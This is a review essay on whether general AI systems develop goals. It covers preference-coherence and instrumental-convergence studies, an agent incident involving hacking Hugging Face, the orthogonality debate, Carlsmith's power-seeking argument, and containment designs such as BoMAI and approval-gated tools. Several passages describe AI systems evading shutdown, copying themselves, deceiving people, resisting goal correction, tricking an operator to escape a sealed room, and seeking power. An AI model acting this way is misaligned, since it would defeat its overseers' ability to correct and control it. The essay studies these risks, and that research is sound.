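Other researchers look for goals in the preferences that models state. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which the model would prefer. They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Each outcome $x$ gets an average utility $\mu_x$ and a spread $\sigma_x$, which allows for some inconsistency. The gap between two outcomes, measured against their combined spread, is:

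$$d = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The predicted chance that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of $d$. For example, if $x$ has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and $y$ has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8, then $d$ is 0.6 and the model should choose $x$ about 73 per cent of the time.

Such utilities explained the answers of more capable models better. Circular preferences, like the tea drinker's, also became rarer as capability increased. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all sets of three options, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time. Larger models also gave lower ratings to futures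 in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that they resist such changes.

These results show that larger models can rank outcomes consistently. A planner could use such a ranking, but a model can have one without a planner that acts on it. Better prediction alone might produce the ranking, because people's writings agree about many outcomes and a better predictor would reproduce that agreement more reliably. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pretraining data explain why large models have similar preferences.

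*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a harder test. The researchers turned statements from the same list into "ladders" of seven versions, from least to most desirable. A ladder might run from a river too dirty for fish to one clean enough to drink. A model that prefers the river to a new library should not switch to the library when the river gets cleaner. They compared each of 100 ladders with 30 other statements and measured the share of comparisons in which the model's rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fell as that statement became more desirable. The average across 16 model set-ups was 59.5 per cent, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning, reached 80.1 per cent.

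Utilities can predict most individual choices even when many ladders fail, because each ladder has six steps and one reversal fails the whole ladder. If every step had an independent 92 per cent chance of being in order, only about 61 per cent of ladders would pass. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the older procedure on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that the researchers had held back.

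The two studies disagree about scale. With reasoning off, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed on 25.3 per cent of comparisons, the middle one on 54.1 and the largest on 41.3. With reasoning on, the smallest reached 58.2, more than the largest without it. But these are three sizes of one model, and Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training small models to copy large ones may make them more consistent. A model can also pass the test by always rejecting the ladder's statement. Consistency may rise as models go from weak to competent and then level off, which would fit both sets of results.

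A model's stated preferences also may not guide what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a gap between models' utilities and their behavior. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), models chose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from these choices described the models' actions much better than stated preferences did. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) cites work by Yamin and colleagues that inferred preferences in a similar way and found only moderate coherence. The strongest evidence that models have consistent preferences thus comes from their statements, which show less about whether they pursue goals than their actions do.

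### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, started from failures instead. A system that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time, while a muddled system should fail in different ways. They split a model's error into a systematic part and a random part, and measured the random share, which they call error-incoherence:

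$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, so its squared bias is 9, its variance is 0 and its incoherence is 0. A second model answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is correct, so its bias is 0, its variance is 9 and its incoherence is 1. Both models have the same total error.

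The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on coding tasks and questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually running each one at least 30 times. Incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent, although about as accurate, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

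Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure, incoherence, only partly supports this. Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance rather than bias, so it can rise simply because systematic errors are shrinking faster than random ones. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has 1 and 3. The larger model makes fewer errors of both kinds, but its incoherence is 75 per cent instead of 40.

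The tasks were also unlikely to reveal a wrong goal. Most had a clear right answer, and the researchers believe the training objectives fitted them well. They warn that systematic error could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. A system that fails randomly may also still be pursuing a goal with determination, just as a beginner at chess may badly want to win and still lose in a different way every game.

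The experiments on blocks, preferences and errors mostly measure different things, because a single model could rank outcomes consistently, measure each block only once and fail at hard coding tasks differently every time. Only the consistency of stated preferences clearly rises with ability, and even that trend is disputed for the most capable models.

### Before and after post-training

Models that differ in ability usually differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them after pretraining. Comparing a pretrained model with its own post-trained versions removes some of these differences.

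Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, did this with two sizes of Qwen3. The test, InstrumentalEval, contains 76 scenarios in which a model might propose to evade shutdown, copy itself or deceive people. Hoscilowicz added a short instruction to each scenario, which either encouraged the model to protect its ability to finish the task or told it to be transparent and accept human control. Another model judged the responses. The table gives the percentage of usable responses that proposed or endorsed such behavior:

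| Model | Told to protect the task | Told to accept control |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, pretrained only | 65.9 | 23.5 |
| 4B, instruction-tuned | 71.8 | 4.2 |
| 4B, trained for long reasoning | 81.7 | 9.9 |
| 30B, pretrained only | 60.0 | 25.4 |
| 30B, instruction-tuned | 81.7 | 2.8 |
| 30B, trained for long reasoning | 73.2 | 4.2 |

Even the pretrained models often produced such plans when encouraged, as one would expect from systems trained on so much text about people and fictional machines. Post-training made the models more likely to produce these plans when encouraged and less likely when discouraged. This looks more like getting better at taking up an assigned goal than like a fixed drive towards survival. But no neutral instruction was tested, so the results don't show what the models would do by default.

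*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same 76 scenarios to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its post-training. The model's developers trained it first on example answers, then on comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that software can check, such as solutions to mathematics and coding problems. The model showed instrumental behavior in 25.0 per cent of responses after the first stage and 38.2 per cent after the second. The rate reached 46.1 per cent early in reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8 per cent by the end. In a 32-billion-parameter version, it fell from 35.5 per cent after the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the end.

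Reinforcement learning therefore did not steadily increase the behavior, even though it directly rewards results. Alparslan and colleagues point out that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little direct reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown. The final decline is better supported than the early peak, where two judge models agreed on only 55 per cent of the labels. The researchers also limited each response to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so if the model began to reason at greater length, some responses may have ended before it proposed anything. They first measured the behavior after the training on example answers, so their results don't show what the model would have done after pretraining alone.

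In the ladder test, the purely pretrained model GLM-4.5 Base passed on 10.1 per cent of comparisons, while the post-trained version passed on 79.5 per cent with reasoning off. Some of this gap may come from the scoring, because Ajayi and colleagues scored the pretrained model from the probabilities it gave to the answers, whereas the other models chose an answer 20 times. Probabilities can reveal a tiny reversal that repeated choices would hide. The pretrained model's preferences also followed an overall trend slightly more closely than the post-trained model's did (a fit of 0.964 against 0.957). Post-training may have removed many small reversals without creating the preferences.

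A more controlled experiment shows that the content of some preferences comes from post-training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained pretrained models on survey questions with answers typical of one group or another, varying each group's share from 0 to 100 per cent. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B sided with Democrats over Republicans almost never after training on one mixture and 99 per cent of the time after training on another. These copies had the same pretraining but opposite preferences, much as the orthogonality thesis would suggest.

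Liu and colleagues also compared five sequences of training methods. On questions that the training covered, all five made the models more one-sided than the data, but the two that ended with reinforcement learning did so least, so the type of training matters as well as the data. The experiment measured preferences about survey answers and did not test whether the models would act to advance them.

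### What an incident can show

Agents outside the laboratory sometimes pursue goals that no person gave them. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took on another AI agent's goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Investigators relied on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in readable language about how to hack the site.

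The incident shows that a harmful goal can spread between agents without a person assigning it to each of them. It can't show that generality produced the goal, which came from a message. Developers typically train agents to complete tasks, give them tools and run them in scaffolds that keep calling the model until it finishes. Any of these could explain why the agents persisted. An equally general model that only answered questions would have had no opportunity to hack anything.

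Incident reports are also a selected sample, since they describe agents that caused trouble and leave out the many runs in which the same models stopped when they should have. Researchers would have to withdraw an assignment and see whether the agents continued to show that a goal outlasts it.

### A decisive experiment

Researchers would have to vary generality and training separately to find out whether generality alone produces goals. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers part of the design for such an experiment. It takes a model partway through pretraining and trains one copy by reinforcement learning, another on correct solutions, and a third on solutions and then by reinforcement learning, using the same questions for both stages. Testing copies from different points in pretraining, without this further training, would add a comparison in which general ability grows but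 the objective remains prediction.

| What varies | What stays fixed | What an increase in goal-directedness would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of pretraining | Prediction as the only objective | Growing generality is enough, or the model is imitating people better |
| Rewards for results or training on solutions | Starting model, questions and final ability | Rewards for results produce goals |
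| Ordinary text or text rewritten as records of who said what | Facts in the data and final ability | Imitation of people produces goals |

The last comparison uses the method that Bengio and colleagues proposed for Scientist AI. Without this comparison, an increase during pretraining could mean only that the model had become better at imitating people.

Every copy would need the same scaffold, tools and instructions, since a scaffold can supply a goal that the model lacks. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) similarly compares the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B using the same scenarios, prompts, scoring and judge, but a general conclusion would require several model families. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) explains that models learn to follow instructions in post-training.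 A pretrained model may therefore fail a test because it continues the prompt instead of responding to it. Giving every copy the same brief training in how to respond would reduce this problem, and researchers could check whether that training had introduced goals.

The copies would also need to be equally good at the skills each task requires, or the researchers would have to correct for ability, as Everitt and colleagues did. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring, among other things, how rigidly a system holds its preferences across tasks and how it persists when its first approach fails. To test persistence, researchers could block the easiest route to an assigned goal. To test whether goals outlast a task, they could use the earlier software bug example, asking each copy to fix the bug and then to put it back so that an alarm can be tested.

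If only the copies rewarded for results refused or secretly left the bug out, the rewards would be the cause, and developers could avoid this behavior by training differently. Changing the rewards would not be enough if copies trained only to predict also behaved this way, did so more often as they became more general, and did so even when they had learned from rewritten text.

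## Does the argument for AI catastrophe use "intelligence" in two senses?

Experiments like these could show which goals training tends to produce. The best-known argument that AI could destroy humanity seems to need less, because it relies only on the claim that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it roughly as follows:

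1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could end the human species.

The second premise is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first, a superintelligence greatly outperforms people in virtually every field of interest to people. It has more of the general intelligence that people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing. In the second, intelligence is skill at finding means to a goal that the system takes as given. Müller and Cannon call this instrumental intelligence, and they think Legg and Hutter's definition fits it.

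If the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, it is invalid. Banks lend money and the Thames has two banks, but it doesn't follow that those two banks lend money. General intelligence presumably includes the instrumental kind, but that doesn't make the argument valid. The second premise would then hold for only one part of a superintelligent mind, and another part might still revise the mind's goals.

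### Giving the word one meaning

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt the second premise. People sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the new ones. A person brought up to count grains of sand, for example, could come to think it a waste of a life. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that reasons better than people in every field couldn't do the same.

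Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises. A chess or Go program that considers only moves on the board isn't dangerous, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They doubt that a system could have the general's wider view without also being able to question its goals.

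Müller and Cannon imagine a Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual argument for catastrophe, it could think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or of killing everyone to improve its chances, but it could not conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon consider this limit arbitrary.

Two extra assumptions might rescue the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals. The other is that a system could see what is right without being motivated to do it. Müller and Cannon reply that each assumption needs its own defence, and that the second would make the orthogonality thesis unnecessary.

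They accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do enormous, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would be the result of superintelligence, and they admit that they may have missed a sound version of the argument.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) responds that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. His main example is Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

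Müller and Cannon list four ways in which such a system might stick to its goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, be able to reflect but never do so, reflect without revising them, or revise them without acting on the result. Häggström rules out the first because a superintelligence can, by definition, do any thinking that people can. He rules out the last because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve. How often it would reflect on its final goal is an open question, and the answer may depend on its design. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether it would revise the goal after reflecting on it.

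Suppose the AI considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing goals is how many paperclips each would lead to. If keeping its goal would lead to a billion paperclips and switching would lead to a thousand, it keeps its goal.

A paperclip-making AI would switch to a different final goal if switching produced more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that threatens to smash the paperclip maker, and every paperclip it finds, unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker complies, the stronger AI will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The paperclip maker agrees, so it has revised its final goal after reflection, but it did so for the sake of paperclips.

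Häggström also finds the complaint about AlphaGo+++ ambiguous. Calling a thought "accessible" to a system could mean that the system can consider it or that the system can conclude it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would not conclude that the moon is. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", AlphaGo+++ can consider whether keeping a promise is better, all else being equal, and correctly conclude that it isn't.

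If "better" has an objective meaning, the program might still conclude that killing everyone is wrong and do it anyway. Moral knowledge would stop every such system only if three contested claims were all true: moral truths exist independently of anyone's goals, any sufficiently intelligent system can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. Häggström doubts that all three are true but can't rule it out, and concedes that the paperclip reasoning assumes that stable final goals are possible. Even if all three were true, people might not be safe, because the moral truth might require turning all matter, including people, into whatever feels the most pleasure.

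Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with the idea of picturing an AI's changing goal as a path that may end somewhere. The path could end at almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is true, but only at the moral one if the three moral claims are true. There are also possibilities in between. If the path could end at any of a handful of goals, developers would have to start the AI at a goal from which reflection led to a good one.

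Häggström suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, but answering Müller and Cannon requires only the weaker claim that noticing new means differs from questioning ends. AIXI, for example, could learn that bribing an opponent earns reward, but it cannot revise the reward, as Müller and Cannon note. This counts against their argument, because it shows that a system can take a general intelligence's wide view of means while its goal stays fixed. Although AIXI is only an ideal, the example still applies because the orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible.

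### Understanding ethics without acting on it

Suppose a system's only final goal is to win games of Go, and it expects to win 1,000 more. A philosopher asks it whether any game is worth a human life. It writes an excellent essay explaining why none is, and it accurately predicts what a decent person would do in a series of hard cases. The philosopher then offers to replace its goal with protecting people. The system declines because it calculates that it would then win only 200 games. It has made no mistake about ethics or about itself, but it ranks futures by how many games it wins rather than by the ethics it described in its essay.

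In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung points out that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. Dung compares a system that reasons well about morality but lacks moral goals to an amoralist, who might be an excellent professor of ethics yet have no motivation to behave well.

Some philosophers hold that nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without feeling some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 41 per cent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view, and about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards the existence of objective moral truths. But the first view concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a system that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. It implies only that such a system had not really made a moral judgement.

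People do change their goals on reflection, and Müller and Cannon rely heavily on this. But many of these changes are shallower than they look. Someone who gives up chocolate after reading how much fat it contains has probably only learned that eating it conflicts with something they wanted more. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives such as hunger, which reflection does not remove.

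A weakness of this defence is that anyone can explain away any change of goal by supposing a deeper one. Häggström similarly argues that an AI that switched to a worthier goal could never have been a true paperclip maximiser. That may be right as a definition, but it doesn't settle whether a real system, whose goals nobody wrote down, will behave differently after thinking about them. A change of goal also need not be an improvement. When Müller and Cannon discussed their paper with readers online, several readers objected that people who reflect on ethics reach opposite conclusions, so a system that revises its goals might move from harmless ones to harmful ones.

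### When an agent keeps its goal

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when an agent that can rewrite its own goal will do so. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug. The bug lets the agent replace its goal with one that every outcome satisfies perfectly. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose the agent would win 90 of its next 100 games if it kept its goal and 10 if it replaced it:

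| Agent | How it judges the future | Value of keeping | Value of replacing | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 90 | 100 | Replaces its goal |
| Ignorant | By its current goal, without foreseeing that it would play differently | 90 | 90 | Either |
| Realistic | By its current goal, foreseeing that it would play differently | 90 | 10 | Keeps its goal |

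Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent changes itself only in ways that do no harm by the standard of its original goal. Häggström's paperclip maker is such an agent, and it would also resist designers who tried to correct a badly chosen goal. The hedonistic agent does revise its goal, but this is not moral progress, because in the worst case it would then care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score.

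Some philosophers deny that an agent has to keep its goal to be rational. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss 2025, with Helena Ward and Jen Semler) argues that an agent makes no mistake by dropping a goal, because afterwards it no longer has the goal that it is failing to achieve. In a forum discussion of the same title, a critic simplifies one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal unless she presses a button on the first day. According to the paper, she is never irrational if she leaves the button alone. The critic answers that she is irrational on the first day, because she still wants a blue wall and makes a choice that she knows will prevent one.

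Much of this dispute is about whether having a goal includes judging the future by it, as the realistic agent does. Rhyss agrees that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also finds that instrumental rationality favours preserving one's desires, even if they are chosen at random. So an agent that can reflect on its goal won't necessarily revise it. Whether a trained system would do so depends on how it judges the future, which we can't infer from its general ability.

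### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon are right that the word "intelligence" causes trouble. In a passage quoted in *the domain of orthogonality*, Bostrom says the orthogonality thesis could hold even if moral facts motivated everyone who fully understood them, because he defines "intelligence" narrowly. *General purpose intelligence*, which defends the thesis, describes "efficiency" as a preferable word.

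Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, replaces superintelligence with three conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A system without it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced capability | Outperforming the best people at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion | A robot vacuum cleaner |
| Agentic planning | Making and carrying out plans towards objectives, using a model of the world | A thermostat |
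| Strategic awareness | A model good enough to show what the system would gain from power over people and its surroundings | AlphaGo, whose model covers only the board |

Strategic awareness provides the general's wide view that Müller and Cannon asked for. A system with strategic awareness understands what an off switch does, but it may have no tendency to revise its goals.

The conditions can also apply to a group of systems. Carlsmith imagines automating a chief executive's work with one system that generates plans, another that predicts earnings, a third that predicts whether human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth that divides the plan into tasks. Together the systems are trying to make the company money, though no single one is. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. This is out of date at least for planning,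 since the agents that set out to hack Hugging Face in July 2026 were pursuing an objective in the real world.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses a different condition, situational awareness, meaning that a system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Situational awareness needs separate tests, because a system could understand how power works without knowing these facts about itself.

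Carlsmith's argument has six premises, each of which assumes the ones before it. The first two are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build systems that meet all three conditions, and that there will be strong incentives to do so. The third is that it will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than systems that would do so but still look attractive to use. The last three are that some systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, that this will permanently disempower nearly everyone, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at more than 10 per cent a year later.

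| Claim | What becomes of it | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI is realistic | Survives in a weaker form, as three conditions | Tests for all three in the same system |
| It would escape human control | Becomes a claim about power-seeking that people fail to stop | How well people detect and correct it |
| Any intelligence can go with any goal | Survives as a claim about what is possible | Which goals training produces, and how hard bad ones are to avoid |
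| People will build such systems | Was unstated | Whether systems without planning or awareness could do the same work |
| Systems with bad goals will seek power | Was unstated | How such systems behave when power would help them |

The original argument did not distinguish what could happen from what probably will. Readers told Müller and Cannon that most people who worry about AI claim only that it could escape control, and the two accepted that this would change the structure of the argument. The orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, but this doesn't establish how likely any particular combination is. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss "extremely powerful" AI and treat conflicting goals, power-seeking and the unimpressive record of alignment techniques as separate challenges.

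Dung notes that developers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, even a game score earned by going round in circles. But it is an open question whether a system could learn a wide range of real-world skills from such arbitrary rewards. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that intelligence could not serve every possible goal, though it grants that a system could understand human morality perfectly without adopting it.

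Among the incentives, Carlsmith gives most weight to the usefulness of planning and strategic awareness, and would be substantially reassured if systems without them could do the same work. Carlsmith also warns against assuming that AI must do a task the way people do, because such predictions have a poor record.

Carlsmith also treats the claim about power-seeking as empirical. How much power an agent seeks depends partly on how easily it can get it. Most people don't devote their lives to getting rich, for example, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Training might also change which plans a system considers. An AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly favours one town during storms might understand that seizing more computers would help it do this, yet never consider such a plan because training had discouraged it. Carlsmith thinks such a system is possible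 but suspects it would be hard to train, because its planning would have to keep passing over a useful option that it could recognise.

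## Safety strategies that keep the components apart

Developers could build the electricity-grid AI in Carlsmith's example without something that a useful plan requires, instead of training it to ignore the plan. A system that models only power lines can't plan to seize computers. A system that only answers questions has no task of its own that extra computers would help with. An agent that cares only about the next hour gains nothing from power it would have next year, and an agent that needs a person's approval for every step has to get that person to approve the plan first.

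### Limiting breadth or goals

Developers already build systems that are very capable but narrow. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, and DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, but neither contains any information about people or off switches. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that tools could provide almost everything people want from AI. The world already has nuclear physicists, for example, and needs tools for them more than it needs an artificial one. Aguirre admits that some cures would take longer with tools alone.

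This strategy requires the system to have narrow knowledge as well as a narrow job. Suppose two systems design batteries. One searches through chemical recipes and has no other knowledge. The other is a general language model whose owner has told it to work only on batteries. The language model still has knowledge of budgets, laboratory staff and computer networks, which it could use if it began to pursue its task too single-mindedly.

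A narrow system, such as a program that only breaks into computers, can also do great harm within its field. CSER's *Paradigms of Artificial General Intelligence and Their Associated Risks*, which describes a research project on generality and safety, asks what trade-offs are safe between general systems of limited capability and narrower, more capable ones. The answer probably depends on the type of harm. A narrow expert on biological viruses is more worrying if someone wants to make a weapon, but a general system is more worrying if the danger is that it outwits the people who control its off switch, because that takes breadth.

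The opposite strategy keeps the breadth and removes the goals. An oracle or a Scientist AI predictor could answer questions on every subject while people decided what to do with the answers. The separation is incomplete because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, a question-answering system in a persistent world is still an agent whose actions consist of text, although text gives it less control over events.

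### An agent that plans only to the end of the episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen et al., 2019) keeps both the breadth and the goal but limits how far ahead the goal reaches. Its theoretical agent, BoMAI, maximises reward as AIXI does, but only the reward in the current episode, which has a fixed maximum number of steps. Cohen and colleagues argue that AIXI would eventually seek unlimited power to control its own reward.

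BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets no reward for the remaining steps.

Suppose an episode has 20 steps, and a helpful answer would earn BoMAI 0.8 at each step, or 16 in total. If BoMAI instead spent five steps persuading the operator to go outside and build a machine that takes over the world on its behalf, it would earn at most 5, because the machine could do nothing until the episode's rewards were final. The helpful answer would earn more however powerful the machine was.

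BoMAI first has to learn that the world works this way. It considers many possible models of the world and plans with the most probable one. In some episodes a human mentor chooses the actions instead, with probability:

$$p_{\text{explore}} = \min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from an episode led by the mentor, and $\eta$ is a constant. Cohen and colleagues prove that this probability falls to zero, because BoMAI has only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, which they call human-level intelligence. They expect BoMAI to do far better than the mentor in practice, since people rarely draw every conclusion their observations support.

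Accurate predictions alone would not make BoMAI safe. The reward is the number the operator types in one model, and the number in a memory cell of the computer in another. Both models fit the data equally well as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. An agent that believed the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the number in that cell.

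Cohen and colleagues therefore give each model a starting weight that shrinks with the memory it needs:

$$w \propto \beta^{\ell}$$

$\ell$ is the number of memory cells that the model uses to work out what happens during an episode, and $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Memory used to update the outside world between episodes doesn't count toward $\ell$. But a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to track those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. If $\beta$ is 0.1, ten extra cells make a model's starting weight ten billion times smaller.

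The safety theorem concerns "benign" models, in which nothing that BoMAI causes outside the room during an episode can affect that episode's rewards. Cohen and colleagues prove that:

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0} P(\text{from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model}) = 1$$

The proof needs several assumptions. BoMAI's set of models must include the true one, so BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives, which no real computer could do. The room must stop information from leaving, and nobody may tamper with the computer. Every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign must also need more memory than the true model. The evidence for this last assumption is thin. Among programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of simulated tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

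The theorem also doesn't establish how many episodes BoMAI needs before it becomes unambitious. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn very early that an open door means no more reward, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. Their argument for this is informal, and it remains so in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work.

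BoMAI's answers may also be convincing rather than correct, because the operator rewards whatever looks right. Cohen and colleagues think that people could deal with this by trial and error, for instance by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against its earlier proposal. Trial and error would work better for a faulty proof than for a faulty vaccine already in use.

In a forum discussion, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, a critic objected that BoMAI's planning method is hopelessly slow. With two possible actions at each step, it has to compare about a million sequences for a 20-step episode and about a billion billion for a 60-step one. The reply was that a practical version would search selectively, as game-playing programs do.

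A short horizon also rules out some kinds of work. BoMAI could propose a drug in one episode, but it could not carry a clinical trial to completion, because the results would arrive after its rewards were final. People would have to run the trial and report the results in a later episode, so they would supply the persistence that long projects require.

### Requiring approval for each step

Limiting autonomy leaves the system free to plan but lets a person decide whether to carry out the plan. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this approach in 2011, as the writer Gwern Branwen recounts in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Karnofsky's "tool" contains a planner, unlike a pure predictor. Like an "agent", it calculates which action would best achieve some result, but it only displays the action instead of carrying it out. Google Maps, for example,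 scores many routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore.

Approval protects people only if they understand what they are approving. Gwern credits Stuart Armstrong with the point that a tool's summary of a plan may leave out the drawback that matters most. People also check less carefully as they come to trust a system. Suppose a system proposes 10,000 steps, ten of them harmful. A reviewer who catches 95 per cent of harmful steps will probably miss at most one, but one who has grown careless and catches half will miss about five.

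People may also choose to give up this protection. *Tools want to become agents* describes an owner asking a tool AI for the best plan that uses all the owner's resources. Those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. The owner could fully understand this recommendation and agree to it.

### Risk by generality, capability and control

In *Exploring AI Safety in Degrees*, Burden and Hernández-Orallo (2020) tried to work out how an agent's properties contribute to risk. They measured capability and generality from a curve of success against difficulty, and added a third property, control, which means low variability in the agent's behavior, not people's control over the agent.

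They expect risk to rise with capability, because people can't fully predict an agent that is better than them at a task. Incompetent systems are also dangerous, but their failures are easier to anticipate. Generality has mixed effects. A general system can do more kinds of task, so checking its safety takes longer, but people can rely on it to do all the easy ones.

Their example is an agent that moves one square at a time around a grid and has to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps. If it enters a pit, it can't get out. The difficulty of a grid is one minus the chance that a random walker would reach the goal. An agent that succeeds only when the goal is nearby is general but not very capable, while one that succeeds only when the goal is in the upper half of the grid is more specialised. The agent's risk is its chance of falling into a pit, averaged over all grids.

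For agent $\pi$ in grid $\mu$, control is:

$$c(\pi,\mu) = H_{\max} - H(\pi,\mu)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the squares the agent visits, which measures how widely its visits are spread, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy. In a grid of 16 squares, $H_{\max}$ is 4 bits. An agent that wanders evenly over the whole grid has an entropy of 4 bits and a control of 0, while one that always takes the same route through four squares has an entropy of 2 bits and a control of 2. An agent's overall control is its average over the grids where it succeeds with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent.

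Burden and Hernández-Orallo argue that more control means less risk, because an agent that rarely strays from a successful path will rarely enter a pit. They do not test this claim, and their argument has a gap. An agent that falls into a pit can't reach the goal, so in any grid where it succeeds at least 95 per cent of the time, it falls into a pit at most 5 per cent of the time. Most of its risk may come from grids where it usually fails, which the measure of control leaves out. For example, an agent that walks straight to the goal in half the grids and straight into a pit in the other half would have high control and a risk of 0.5. An agent that wanders a little in every grid but falls into a pit only 3 per cent of the time would have less control but be much safer.

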